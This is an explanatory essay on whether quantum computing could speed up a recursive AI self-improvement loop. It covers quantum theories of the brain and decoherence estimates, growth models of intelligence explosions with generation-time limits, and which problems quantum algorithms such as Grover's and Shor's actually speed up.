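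Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that quantum collapse might happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that act as scaffolding inside cells. In Penrose and Hameroff's joint theory, the proteins in the tube walls work as qubits, and their coordinated collapses produce moments of consciousness.

Penrose's theory of understanding, however, counts against human-level AI on ordinary quantum computers as much as on classical ones. A classical computer with enough time and memory can simulate any quantum computer, so neither could carry out the non-computable process that Penrose thinks understanding requires. If he is right, an artificial mind would need a machine that uses the new physics of gravitational collapse, and nobody knows how to build one.

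A weaker view is that the brain is an ordinary quantum computer. The difficulty with this is decoherence, in which a superposition is lost once anything in its surroundings carries away information about which state the system is in. Engineers often cool quantum devices to extremely low temperatures for this reason, but the brain is warm, wet and full of moving particles.

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) calculated how long a superposition in the brain could last. Suppose a neuron is in a superposition of firing and resting. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition each of these ions is both inside and outside the cell. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to give away an ion's position. If there are *N* ions and each collides at a rate of *Λ* times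 per second, the superposition lasts about

*τ = 1 / (NΛ).*

A superposition of one ion would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and one of a million ions would last 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A neuron takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to fire, so the million-ion superposition would disappear about ten million billion times too soon to play any part in the firing. Tegmark also found that an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule would stay in a superposition of two positions for about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

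In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accept Tegmark's result for neurons but say that no current quantum theory of the mind relies on such superpositions. They reject his result for microtubules because they argue that he analysed the wrong process. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, a protein is in a superposition of two shapes, and its atomic nuclei are displaced by about their own width. Tegmark had assumed a displacement about ten million times larger. With this and other corrections, Hagan and colleagues calculate that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They think it could last up to a tenth of a second if ordered water and a gel of protein fibres also shield the microtubules.

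They also point out that in Tegmark's formula, superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, found that the formula is an approximation that fails near absolute zero but remains usable at body temperature, so this objection does not save the theory. Their own estimates depend on how they model the electrical forces.

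| Estimate by | What is in superposition | How long it lasts, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and resting | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | A disturbance in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues | The shape of a microtubule protein | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, or up to 10⁻¹ with shielding |
| Rosa and Faber | A microtubule state, treated as a charge | 10⁻⁹ |
| Rosa and Faber | A microtubule state, treated as a dipole | 10⁻¹⁶ |

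Rosa and Faber conclude that Penrose and Hameroff's theory is incompatible with decoherence, though they think some other quantum account of the brain might survive. The estimates for microtubules differ by a factor of up to a million billion, so the answer depends on each team's assumptions.

Experiments have narrowed the gap a little. Ma and Wang describe measurements in which energy from absorbed light moved along microtubules in a way that suggests a quantum effect lasting about 10⁻⁸ seconds. The time that superpositions must last has also fallen, from 25 milliseconds in the original theory to the 10⁻⁷ seconds its supporters have used since 2014. Most of the measurements were made on material outside a living brain, and nobody has independently established that the conditions the theory requires exist inside one. Rats given a drug to stabilise their microtubules were harder to anaesthetise,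 which suggests that microtubules have a role in anaesthesia but not that they compute with qubits.

Most of this dispute is about consciousness, which may have little to do with how well a machine can do research. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose that an experience arises whenever a superposition forms, and they suggest testing this by linking a brain to a quantum computer. But they also say that intelligence and consciousness have no obvious connection, since a toothache fills a person's awareness without anything intelligent going on. Also, not every quantum theory of the mind makes the brain a quantum computer. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark under the same title, defends a theory that depends on decoherence and not on the effects that quantum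 computers use.

Loosemore and Goertzel add that even if the brain did use quantum computing, that would not show that intelligence requires it, because the same problem can often be solved in several ways. Classical machines already write code and contribute to AI research, so quantum hardware could only be required for abilities they still lack. Such a requirement would delay a takeoff rather than hasten it.

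### Why the two ideas fit together so easily

A runaway loop needs ever greater speed, and Solomonoff warned that nobody could guarantee another new technology to provide it. Quantum computing seems to be that technology, although, unlike a faster classical chip, it would not speed up most programs. Adler argues in his post that the old source of speed is running out and that a much stronger one has arrived just in time for self-improving AI.

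The word "exponential" makes quantum computing and AI progress easier to confuse because it is used for three different quantities. The number of amplitudes needed to describe a quantum state grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Some quantum algorithms save an exponential number of steps on particular problems. Effective compute for AI has grown exponentially with time. None of these facts implies the others.

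Vagueness probably helps as well. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI attract belief and investment partly because they lie too far in the future for anyone to check. The paper also notes that technologies with broad or unclear uses attract more varied expectations than those with a narrow purpose. Quantum computing is one of these technologies, so a forecast that combines it with AGI is even harder to check than a forecast about either alone. This may explain why the picture lasts, but it does not show that the picture is false.

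### Three claims that can be tested

Without the parallel universes and the theories of consciousness, the picture comes down to three claims about machines:

1. Quantum hardware would search far faster. Improving an AI involves looking through possible programs, designs and settings, and a quantum computer would find good ones in far fewer steps than a classical computer needs.
2. Quantum hardware would train or run AI far faster. A laboratory would get a better model, or more copies of the same one, than it could get by spending the same money on classical chips.
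3. Quantum hardware would itself improve quickly once AI designs it. Each generation of AI would shorten the time needed to design, build and test the next quantum computer.

The claim about hardware design can't sustain the loop by itself. If quantum computers improved every month but were no better than classical chips at searching for improvements or at training and running AI, AI progress would be no faster. If they did help with search or training but improved slowly, AI research would get a one-off speed-up, and any further acceleration would have to come from something else.

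## When does a self-improvement loop keep accelerating?

A self-improvement loop keeps accelerating if each percentage gain in capability takes less time than the one before it. Most researchers model this with a single equation, in which one number determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. The equation assumes that each improvement instantly helps with the next. In an analysis published in August 2026, Ord shows that the results change when each cycle of the loop takes time.

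### One equation and three kinds of growth

Let *A* be the capability of an AI system and *dA/dt* the rate at which it rises. The usual equation is

*dA/dt = kA^p*,

where *A^p* means *A* raised to the power *p*. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* measures how much a more capable AI helps, because doubling *A* multiplies the rate of progress by 2^*p*.

Acceleration depends on the percentage growth rate, *dA/dt* divided by *A*, which equals *kA^(p−1)*. As capability rises, this rate falls if *p* is below 1, stays constant if *p* is 1, and rises if *p* is above 1. If capability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, the initial growth rate is 0.5 a year for any value of *p*.

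| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With an exponent of 0.5, the solution is *A* = (1 + *t*/4)², and with 1.5 it is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/4)², which goes to infinity as *t* approaches four years.

Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with an exponent below 1 as "fizzling out", though it never stops and, in the example, reaches 100 after 36 years. They call growth with an exponent above 1 self-sustaining acceleration, because the growth rate keeps rising even if nobody adds more people or chips.

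Even when the exponent *p* is above 1, the singularity may be many years away. Starting from a capability of 1, it comes after 1/((*p* − 1)*k*) years. If *k* is 0.5, that is four years for *p* = 1.5, twenty years for *p* = 1.1 and two hundred years for *p* = 1.01.

### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that many recent papers apply to AI. In the form Ord uses, it is

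*dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)*.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each one. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures the loss from duplicated effort. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

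With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so growth slows down. Technology has nevertheless grown exponentially, which Jones explains by saying that it allowed the population to grow and so supplied more and more researchers.

AI can supply researchers much faster than population growth can. If AI does all the research, labour is again the product *L = C × A*, with *C* for computing power and *A* for the AI's efficiency. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

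*dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)*.

If computing power stays fixed, *δC^λ* is a constant and plays the part of *k*. The exponent is therefore

*p = 1 + λ − β*,

which is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^*β*. The loop accelerates if the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder ideas.

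For example, suppose *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5. The exponent is 1.3, and each doubling takes about 81% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones together take about 4.3 years. If the two values are swapped, the exponent is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before.

Ord calls the equation something of a lower bound because it includes only the quantity of AI labour, and the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

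The letter *r* has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use it for the returns to research, *λ/β*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Both quantities equal 1 when *λ* equals *β*, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but they usually differ in size. In the example above, the exponent is 1.3 and the returns to research are 1.6. The two are nearly equal when *β* is close to 1, as in the values Li and colleagues use for illustration, so the difference is easy to miss.

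*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends models of this kind with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress reached a singularity within six years.

### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

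In the equation *dA/dt = kA^p*, growth that eventually overtakes every exponential curve, known as super-exponential growth, always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. If the rate of progress can be any function *f(A)*, then a small gain *dA* takes a time of *dA/f(A)*. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total wait,

*t\* = ∫ dA/f(A)*.

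There is a singularity only if this total is finite. For *f(A) = A* log *A* the total is infinite, but capability still grows doubly exponentially, the pattern Neven claimed for quantum chips. With time measured in years, capability squares itself about every eight months.

Ord suggests that such a function might arise if the number of AI researchers is proportional to *A* and each one's output rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from each other. But this pattern occupies only a narrow zone between exponential growth and growth that reaches a singularity. A little duplicated effort, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, would be enough to push growth out of that zone. On this argument alone, super-exponential growth without a singularity would have little practical importance.

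### Each trip round the loop takes time

An improved AI cannot help with research until somebody has trained, tested and deployed it. Ord compares this delay to the one in audio feedback, the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are usually too short to notice, and a smooth equation describes them well enough, but steps in AI development can last months or years.

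Let *Aₙ* be the capability after *n* loops and *Tₙ* the generation time of the *n*th loop. If every loop takes the same time, a singularity is impossible however large the gains, because by any given date the AI has finished a finite number of loops and each has added a finite amount. Even if each loop roughly squares capability, which would give a singularity in the smooth equation, growth is only doubly exponential.

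A singularity is possible if the loops get shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirements:

- the generation times, *T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …*, must have a finite sum;
- the gains in capability must have an infinite sum.

Capability passes every finite level by a fixed date if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. If the times had an infinite sum, the AI would complete only finitely many loops before any date, and if the gains had a finite sum, capability would stay below some ceiling even after infinitely many loops. The four-year series of halving waits, which Ord credits to Solomonoff, meets both requirements.

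Even very large gains can't produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability by 2^*A*. This loop has no singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. In the second, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability, but the loop still has a singularity because its generation times shrink just fast enough to have a finite sum.

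We can infer very little about whether a takeoff would be rapid from whether growth is singular. If both loops start from a capability of 1, then after 25 months the loop without a singularity has reached a number with 620 digits, while the loop with a singularity has reached about 3. The latter reaches about 70 after fifty years, and its singularity comes after about a century.

Generation time is also different from doubling time, which people quote more often. If each three-month loop brings more doublings than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Shrinking doubling times indicate super-exponential growth but do not show that a singularity is coming.

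Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the Jones-based equation. With their illustrative values and no delay, software quality becomes infinite after about 17 months. Any fixed delay before improvements reach the AI workforce, however short, removes this singularity. With a three-month delay, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run.

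They caution that their proof does not cover a system with a second, instant route for feedback. Some loops in AI development are nearly instant, such as when an AI rewrites its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. But Ord thinks such a loop would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

### A loop with a minimum length

Suppose capability doubles with each cycle of self-improvement. The first cycle takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, but no cycle can take less than three months.

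| Loops completed | Length of latest loop, in years | Time elapsed, in years | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 32 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 5 | 512 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 6 | 8,192 |

With the minimum loop time, capability at year four is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite. It then grows 16-fold a year, because four loops fit into each year. If the loop had never shortened, capability at year four would have been only 4 times its starting level.

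This example contains an intelligence explosion, since the growth rate rises for several years, but the explosion ends once the loop reaches its minimum length. Growth is then ordinary exponential growth at a much higher rate. Whether this is a rapid takeoff depends on the minimum loop length. If going from human-level to far superhuman AI took ten doublings, it would take two and a half years with a three-month loop and ten weeks with a one-week loop.

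In one scenario that Ord finds quite plausible, human researchers first produce exponential growth, and the growth rate then rises as AI takes over the work and shortens the loop. Once each generation takes close to the minimum possible time, growth settles into a faster exponential. It finally levels off as capability approaches some limit.

The gain from each loop also matters. If each loop added a fixed amount of capability instead of doubling it, growth would become linear once the loops stopped getting shorter. If each loop multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, growth would remain super-exponential even with a minimum generation time.

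Researchers disagree about how far the generation time could fall. In Ord's examples, it takes seconds to produce a better scaffold, months to produce a better method of pretraining (the first main stage of training a model), and decades to produce a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the generation time could keep falling, because better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient and AI could perhaps keep making them faster. Ord accepts that the loop could shorten by a substantial factor but expects it to reach a limit.

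Forethought's argument is a good reason to think that the minimum generation time is well below today's, but not that it is zero. A rapid takeoff does not require it to be zero. A minimum above zero would stop the equations in the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues from holding all the way to the singularity, but growth could still accelerate sharply for part of those six years, as the model predicts.

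### Early data fit too many curves

In the first table, capability after one year is 1.6, 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the exponent. Real measurements of AI capability are too rough to tell these values apart reliably, even though one of the curves becomes infinite three years later.

Better measurements would not fully solve the problem. Ord points out that a singularity depends on the whole future of the loop, so no finite stretch of data can confirm one or rule it out unless we already know the shape of the curve. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Those figures could be the start of a singularity, but they also fit a growth rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Capability would then follow the curve *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. It would be roughly 1,300 times the starting level after a year and 3 trillion times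 after two, but finite at every date.

A real acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and give an example in which training depends on two processes, each of which initially uses half of the compute. If AI learns to improve only one of them, researchers would see rapid and perhaps accelerating gains at first. But even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve, so the gains would stall at a twofold improvement unless AI also began to improve the other process.

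Li and colleagues calculated how long it would take to recognise an acceleration under ideal conditions. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and each one raises software quality by the same percentage. The average wait between improvements stays constant if growth is steady and gets shorter after each improvement if growth is accelerating. An observer sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. The observer must decide whether growth is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

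| Effect of each improvement on quality | Improvements needed | Average months before the decision | Average months left until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% higher | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Twice as high | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Ten times as high | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The months are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that progress made of many small steps gives much more warning than progress made of a few large ones. Even the figures for small steps are optimistic, because a real observer would also have to estimate how strong the acceleration is. Li and colleagues show that if the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations could rule it out.

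Their test can succeed because their model allows only two curves. Ord objects that nobody knows which curves are possible in reality. He still thinks evidence of an exponent above 1 over some period should raise confidence in an explosion, but that researchers should also look at whether the exponent is changing and how far the generation time could fall. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

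The speed of progress alone is an even weaker guide. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that a loop can begin to amplify its own gains before anybody notices an acceleration, and that progress can be fast even when the loop dampens its gains, if a laboratory keeps adding money and chips. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure whether each improvement makes AI better at producing the next one.

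### The scale used for capability

The equations treat *A* as a number, but there is no agreed way to assign a number to intelligence, as the chess ratings showed. If one researcher measures *A* and another measures the logarithm of *A*, they can disagree about whether growth is super-exponential.

Ord finds that a singularity depends less on this choice. If *A* passes every finite level by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so the two researchers would agree on whether and when a singularity occurs.

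Two scales could still give different results if only one of them has an upper limit. A program that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in 1,000. If a program never fails, its capability is infinite when measured by the number of tasks between failures, but only 100% when measured by the percentage it gets right. Ord compares this to early mathematical descriptions of a black hole, which had a singularity at the black hole's outer edge that physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

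This matters for the time horizon, a popular measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the computer-based tasks that an AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on such tasks, but the AI might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

Efficiency, the quantity in the Jones-based equation, has a similar weakness. Much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods master skills that have no such check. A singularity in efficiency therefore need not produce an AI better than people at everything.

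### What faster hardware does to the curve

Hardware enters the Jones-based equation through *C*, which is part of the constant *k*, not the exponent. If new machines make *k* ten times as large in the first example, an exponent of 0.5 gives a capability of 121 after four years instead of 4, but the growth rate still falls as capability rises. With an exponent of 1.5, the singularity comes in under five months instead of four years. The new machines bring progress forward in both cases, but they do not turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

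*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches the same conclusion with a different model. It defines a reproduction number, which compares how much a gain in capability raises research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes. If the number is above 1, gains amplify from one cycle to the next. In the basic model, extra computing power doesn't change the number because it speeds up both effects equally.

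In that model, the length of each cycle limits how fast an advantage can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an advantage can grow at most 2.25-fold (1.5 × 1.5) in a year, even with unlimited research effort. With three-month cycles, the limit would be about fivefold a year.

The economist Phil Trammell distinguishes between more chips and faster chips in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once. But many of the calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so only advances such as faster-running chips shorten the experiment itself.

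Trammell thinks the usual growth models are wrong to allow arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, since they would have to design, install and test several rounds of changes. How much a growing AI workforce helps would then depend on how quickly the methods for dividing up and combining its work improve. If they improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual models' results hold. If they lag behind the workforce but still improve faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these cases is closest to the truth.

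Faster chips shorten the loop, but a single upgrade shortens it only once. Suppose new hardware halves every generation time in the example with the minimum length, including the minimum. Capability then reaches 32 after two years instead of four, and afterwards grows 256-fold a year instead of 16-fold. The loop still has a minimum length, so growth still has no singularity. The minimum would disappear only if the hardware kept getting faster and every other step in the loop kept up with it.

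This also applies to a quantum computer, if it can speed up AI research at all. A fixed speed advantage would move the curve forward without changing its shape. An advantage that grew as the AI took on larger problems could change the shape too, so it matters which tasks a quantum computer speeds up and by how much.

A one-time gain could still be dangerous. Ord gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, with which each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. Safety researchers, companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new ability. If going from human-level to far superhuman AI would otherwise have taken five years, it would take six months, which is a rapid takeoff even though the growth curve would have the same shape.

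## Which problems does a quantum computer solve in fewer steps?

A quantum computer solves a problem in far fewer steps than a classical one only if the problem has some structure that interference can exploit. For a search with no structure, it can at best reduce *N* steps to about the square root of *N*. Quantum computers cannot compute any function that classical computers can't, so the only gain is in time.

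### Searching a list of a trillion

Suppose a computer has to find the one right answer among *N* candidates, and can learn about a candidate only by running a checking routine on it, which counts as one query. A classical computer needs about *N*/2 queries on average. A quantum computer can run the routine on all the candidates in superposition, but it has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel before measuring the qubits.

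The computer scientist Lov Grover found a way to do this in 1996. Take a list of four candidates. Each starts with an amplitude of ½, which gives it a one-in-four chance of being the one that appears. Grover's algorithm then performs two operations:

1. It runs the checking routine in a way that reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude. The amplitudes are now ½, ½, ½ and −½, and their average is ¼.
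2. It reflects every amplitude about that average. The wrong answers were ¼ above the average, so they move to ¼ below it, which is 0. The right answer was ¾ below, so it moves to ¾ above, which is 1.

Reading the qubits now gives the right answer with certainty after one query. Nobody had to know the answer in advance, because the routine reverses the sign of whichever candidate passes the check, and the reflection treats all candidates alike.

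Longer lists need more rounds. With a trillion candidates, each amplitude starts at one millionth. The first round raises the right answer's amplitude to about three millionths and the second raises it to five millionths. After *k* rounds it is

*sin((2k + 1)θ)*, where *sin θ = 1/√N*.

This reaches 1 after about (π/4)√*N* rounds, or roughly 785,000 for a trillion candidates.

| Queries | Amplitude of the right answer | Chance of reading it | Chance that a classical search has found it |
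|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 9 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 4% | 1 in 10 million |
| 392,699 | 0.71 | 50% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 785,398 | 1 | almost 100% | 1 in 1.3 million |

Further rounds shrink the right answer's amplitude, and after about 1.57 million queries it is back near zero, so the algorithm has to stop at the right moment.

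Cutting *N* steps to about √*N* is called a quadratic speedup. Here it reduces an average of 500 billion queries to 785,000, but very large searches remain infeasible. The earlier search for the best 1,000-bit successor program would still take about 10¹⁵⁰ queries. If a classical computer can search every program of 40 bits, a quantum computer with equally fast queries can search every program of about 80 bits.

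Extra machines also speed up Grover's search less than they speed up an ordinary search. Splitting a list equally among 100 classical computers makes the search 100 times faster, but splitting it among 100 quantum computers makes Grover's search only ten times faster, because its number of steps grows with the square root of the list's length.

A quadratic speedup could turn a slowing improvement loop into an accelerating one, depending on whether a more efficient AI makes each query faster or supplies more machines. Suppose, unrealistically, that every advance in AI came from an unstructured search, that the list of candidates grew longer as ideas became harder to find, and that a more efficient AI supplied more machines to search it. Grover's search would reduce the queries per machine to about the square root of their number. In the earlier example of a slowing loop, each doubling of efficiency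 would then take about 11% longer than the last, instead of 23%. Each wait would be much shorter, but the loop would still slow down. If the AI made each query faster instead of adding machines, the same loop could accelerate. Real research is much less blind than this, because researchers learn from the candidates that fail.

### Why no quantum algorithm beats the square root

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm for unstructured search can improve on Grover's by more than a constant factor.

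Any algorithm that makes *T* queries can be run with a checking routine that rejects all *N* candidates. At each query, the algorithm spreads its amplitude over the candidates, and the squares of those amplitudes add up to at most 1. Over the whole run, they add up to at most *T*, so for at least one candidate the squared amplitudes add up to at most *T/N*.

Now make that neglected candidate the right answer and run the algorithm again. The only change is that each query reverses the sign of this candidate's amplitude. If the amplitude at query *t* is *aₜ*, the reversal moves the state of the computer by a distance of at most 2|*aₜ*|. Over all the queries, the total movement is at most

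*2(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_T|) ≤ 2√(T × T/N) = 2T/√N.*

The inequality holds because *T* numbers whose squares add up to *S* can themselves add up to at most √(*TS*).

With a trillion candidates and 1,000 queries, the limit is 0.002, so the existence of a right answer can make any measurement result at most 0.2 percentage points more likely. Running the algorithm therefore gives almost no information about whether there is a right answer. The algorithm would need at least 250,000 queries to change any probability by 50 percentage points.

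The proof assumes that an algorithm can learn about the candidates only by querying the checking routine. If the problem contains other clues to the answer, a classical or quantum algorithm may do much better.

### How Shor's algorithm uses a repeating pattern

The best-known example is Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring whole numbers. It turns factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats, rather than searching through possible factors.

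One way to factor 15 is to choose another number, such as 7, and list the remainders when its powers are divided by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then they repeat, so the period is four. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the two factors are 3 and 5. Some starting numbers fail, and then one tries another.

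For a number with hundreds of digits, the period can also have hundreds of digits, so no classical computer could list the sequence until it repeats. A quantum computer can put a huge range of powers into superposition and calculate all the remainders together. It then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which gives each possible frequency an amplitude made up of contributions from the whole sequence. These contributions reinforce each other when the frequency fits the period and almost cancel otherwise. Reading the qubits therefore gives a frequency that fits, and ordinary arithmetic recovers the period from a few such readings.

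Using Shor's algorithm, a quantum computer can factor a whole number in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of digits. The best known classical methods need a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial. People usually call this an exponential speedup, although those methods take somewhat less than exponential time. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible.

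### Do very large savings need structure?

Shor's algorithm works because its input is guaranteed to repeat, which is very unusual. Only one in 2⁹⁹⁹'⁰⁰⁰ million-bit strings repeats every 1,000 bits. Aaronson and the computer scientist Andris Ambainis asked whether, without such a guarantee, a quantum algorithm can answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer queries than a classical one.

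According to one conjecture, if a quantum algorithm makes *T* queries, each reading one bit of the input, then some classical algorithm can closely estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes on most inputs. The number of queries the classical algorithm needs grows only polynomially with *T*.

Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* traces the conjecture to work on a related problem around 1999. A proof announced in 2019 failed when another mathematician found a flaw in it. Turturean proved the conjecture in November 2026 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. Turturean chose the problem and built a research system in which copies of a non-public Anthropic model looked for existing ideas, proposed and tested new ones, and supervised each other. The proof checker Lean has verified the result, and *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture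 via the completion framework* (2026) gives another proof.

The argument replaces the quantum algorithm with a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*, that gives the probability that the algorithm answers yes. Turturean proved that if such a polynomial varies noticeably from input to input, flipping at least one of the bits changes its value noticeably on average. The classical algorithm reads the bit with the largest average effect, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats until what remains is almost constant.

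A polynomial that depends only a little on each bit can still be easy for a classical algorithm to estimate on nearly all inputs. For example, no single bit has much effect on the average of a million bits, but this average is very close to one half on nearly all inputs, so the algorithm can answer "one half" without reading any bits.

Turturean also gives an explicit limit on the number of classical queries,

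*(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ δ⁸)*,

where *ε* is the permitted error in the probability and *δ* is the fraction of inputs on which the estimate may fail. If the quantum algorithm makes ten queries and both *ε* and *δ* are 0.1, the limit is about 7 × 10³⁴. Any stored input is far shorter than that, so reading the whole of it would be cheaper. The result is about how costs grow, and it does not provide a practical way to replace a quantum computer. Better proofs may lower the limit.

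"Most inputs" means most strings of random bits, and the inputs that people care about are rarely random. Periodic sequences are among the exceptions. Computer programs and training data also make up a tiny share of all strings, so the theorem does not settle whether a quantum computer could save many queries on them. The theorem is also compatible with Grover's search, because a list with only one right answer is an extremely unusual input. If each of a trillion candidates passed or failed by the toss of a coin, about half would pass, and a classical computer would need about two tries to find one.

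The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that the equivalent claim is false for search problems, in which the algorithm has to produce an answer of many bits. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem based on a random function that a quantum algorithm solves with exponentially fewer queries than a classical one. Improving an AI is closer to solving a search problem than to answering a yes-or-no question, so the theorem's restriction matters here, though Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem has no obvious connection with AI design.

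Counting queries leaves out the time a computer spends calculating between them. Choosing the most influential bit might take a classical computer a very long time. Nobody has proved that quantum computers beat classical ones in total running time on any yes-or-no problem, although most researchers expect that they do. Blanc and colleagues show that giving the algorithms access to a random function would not make this much easier to prove.

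### Which of the larger savings does AI development need?

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists problems with good evidence of a more than quadratic speedup in running time. It leaves out quadratic speedups because they are often unlikely to make up for the overheads of early error-corrected quantum computers, whose operations are slow. The table groups these problems by type and adds the most plausible use of each in AI development.

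| Type of problem | Examples | Possible use in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden patterns in algebra | Factoring, discrete logarithms | None obvious; the main use is breaking encryption |
| Quantum simulation | Energies and behaviour of molecules and materials | New materials for chips |
| Linear algebra | Linear equations, vibrations and waves | Training, if the data can be loaded quickly |
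| Planted inference | Finding a pattern hidden in noisy data | Perhaps some kinds of learning |
| Optimisation | Fitting a polynomial to as many conditions as possible | Unclear |
| Topology | The Jones polynomial, which helps to tell knots apart | None obvious |

Most of the computation in today's AI goes into multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), and most of the research goes into finding better code, designs and data. The list of problems that a quantum computer solves in fewer steps doesn't include general matrix multiplication or the search for better programs.

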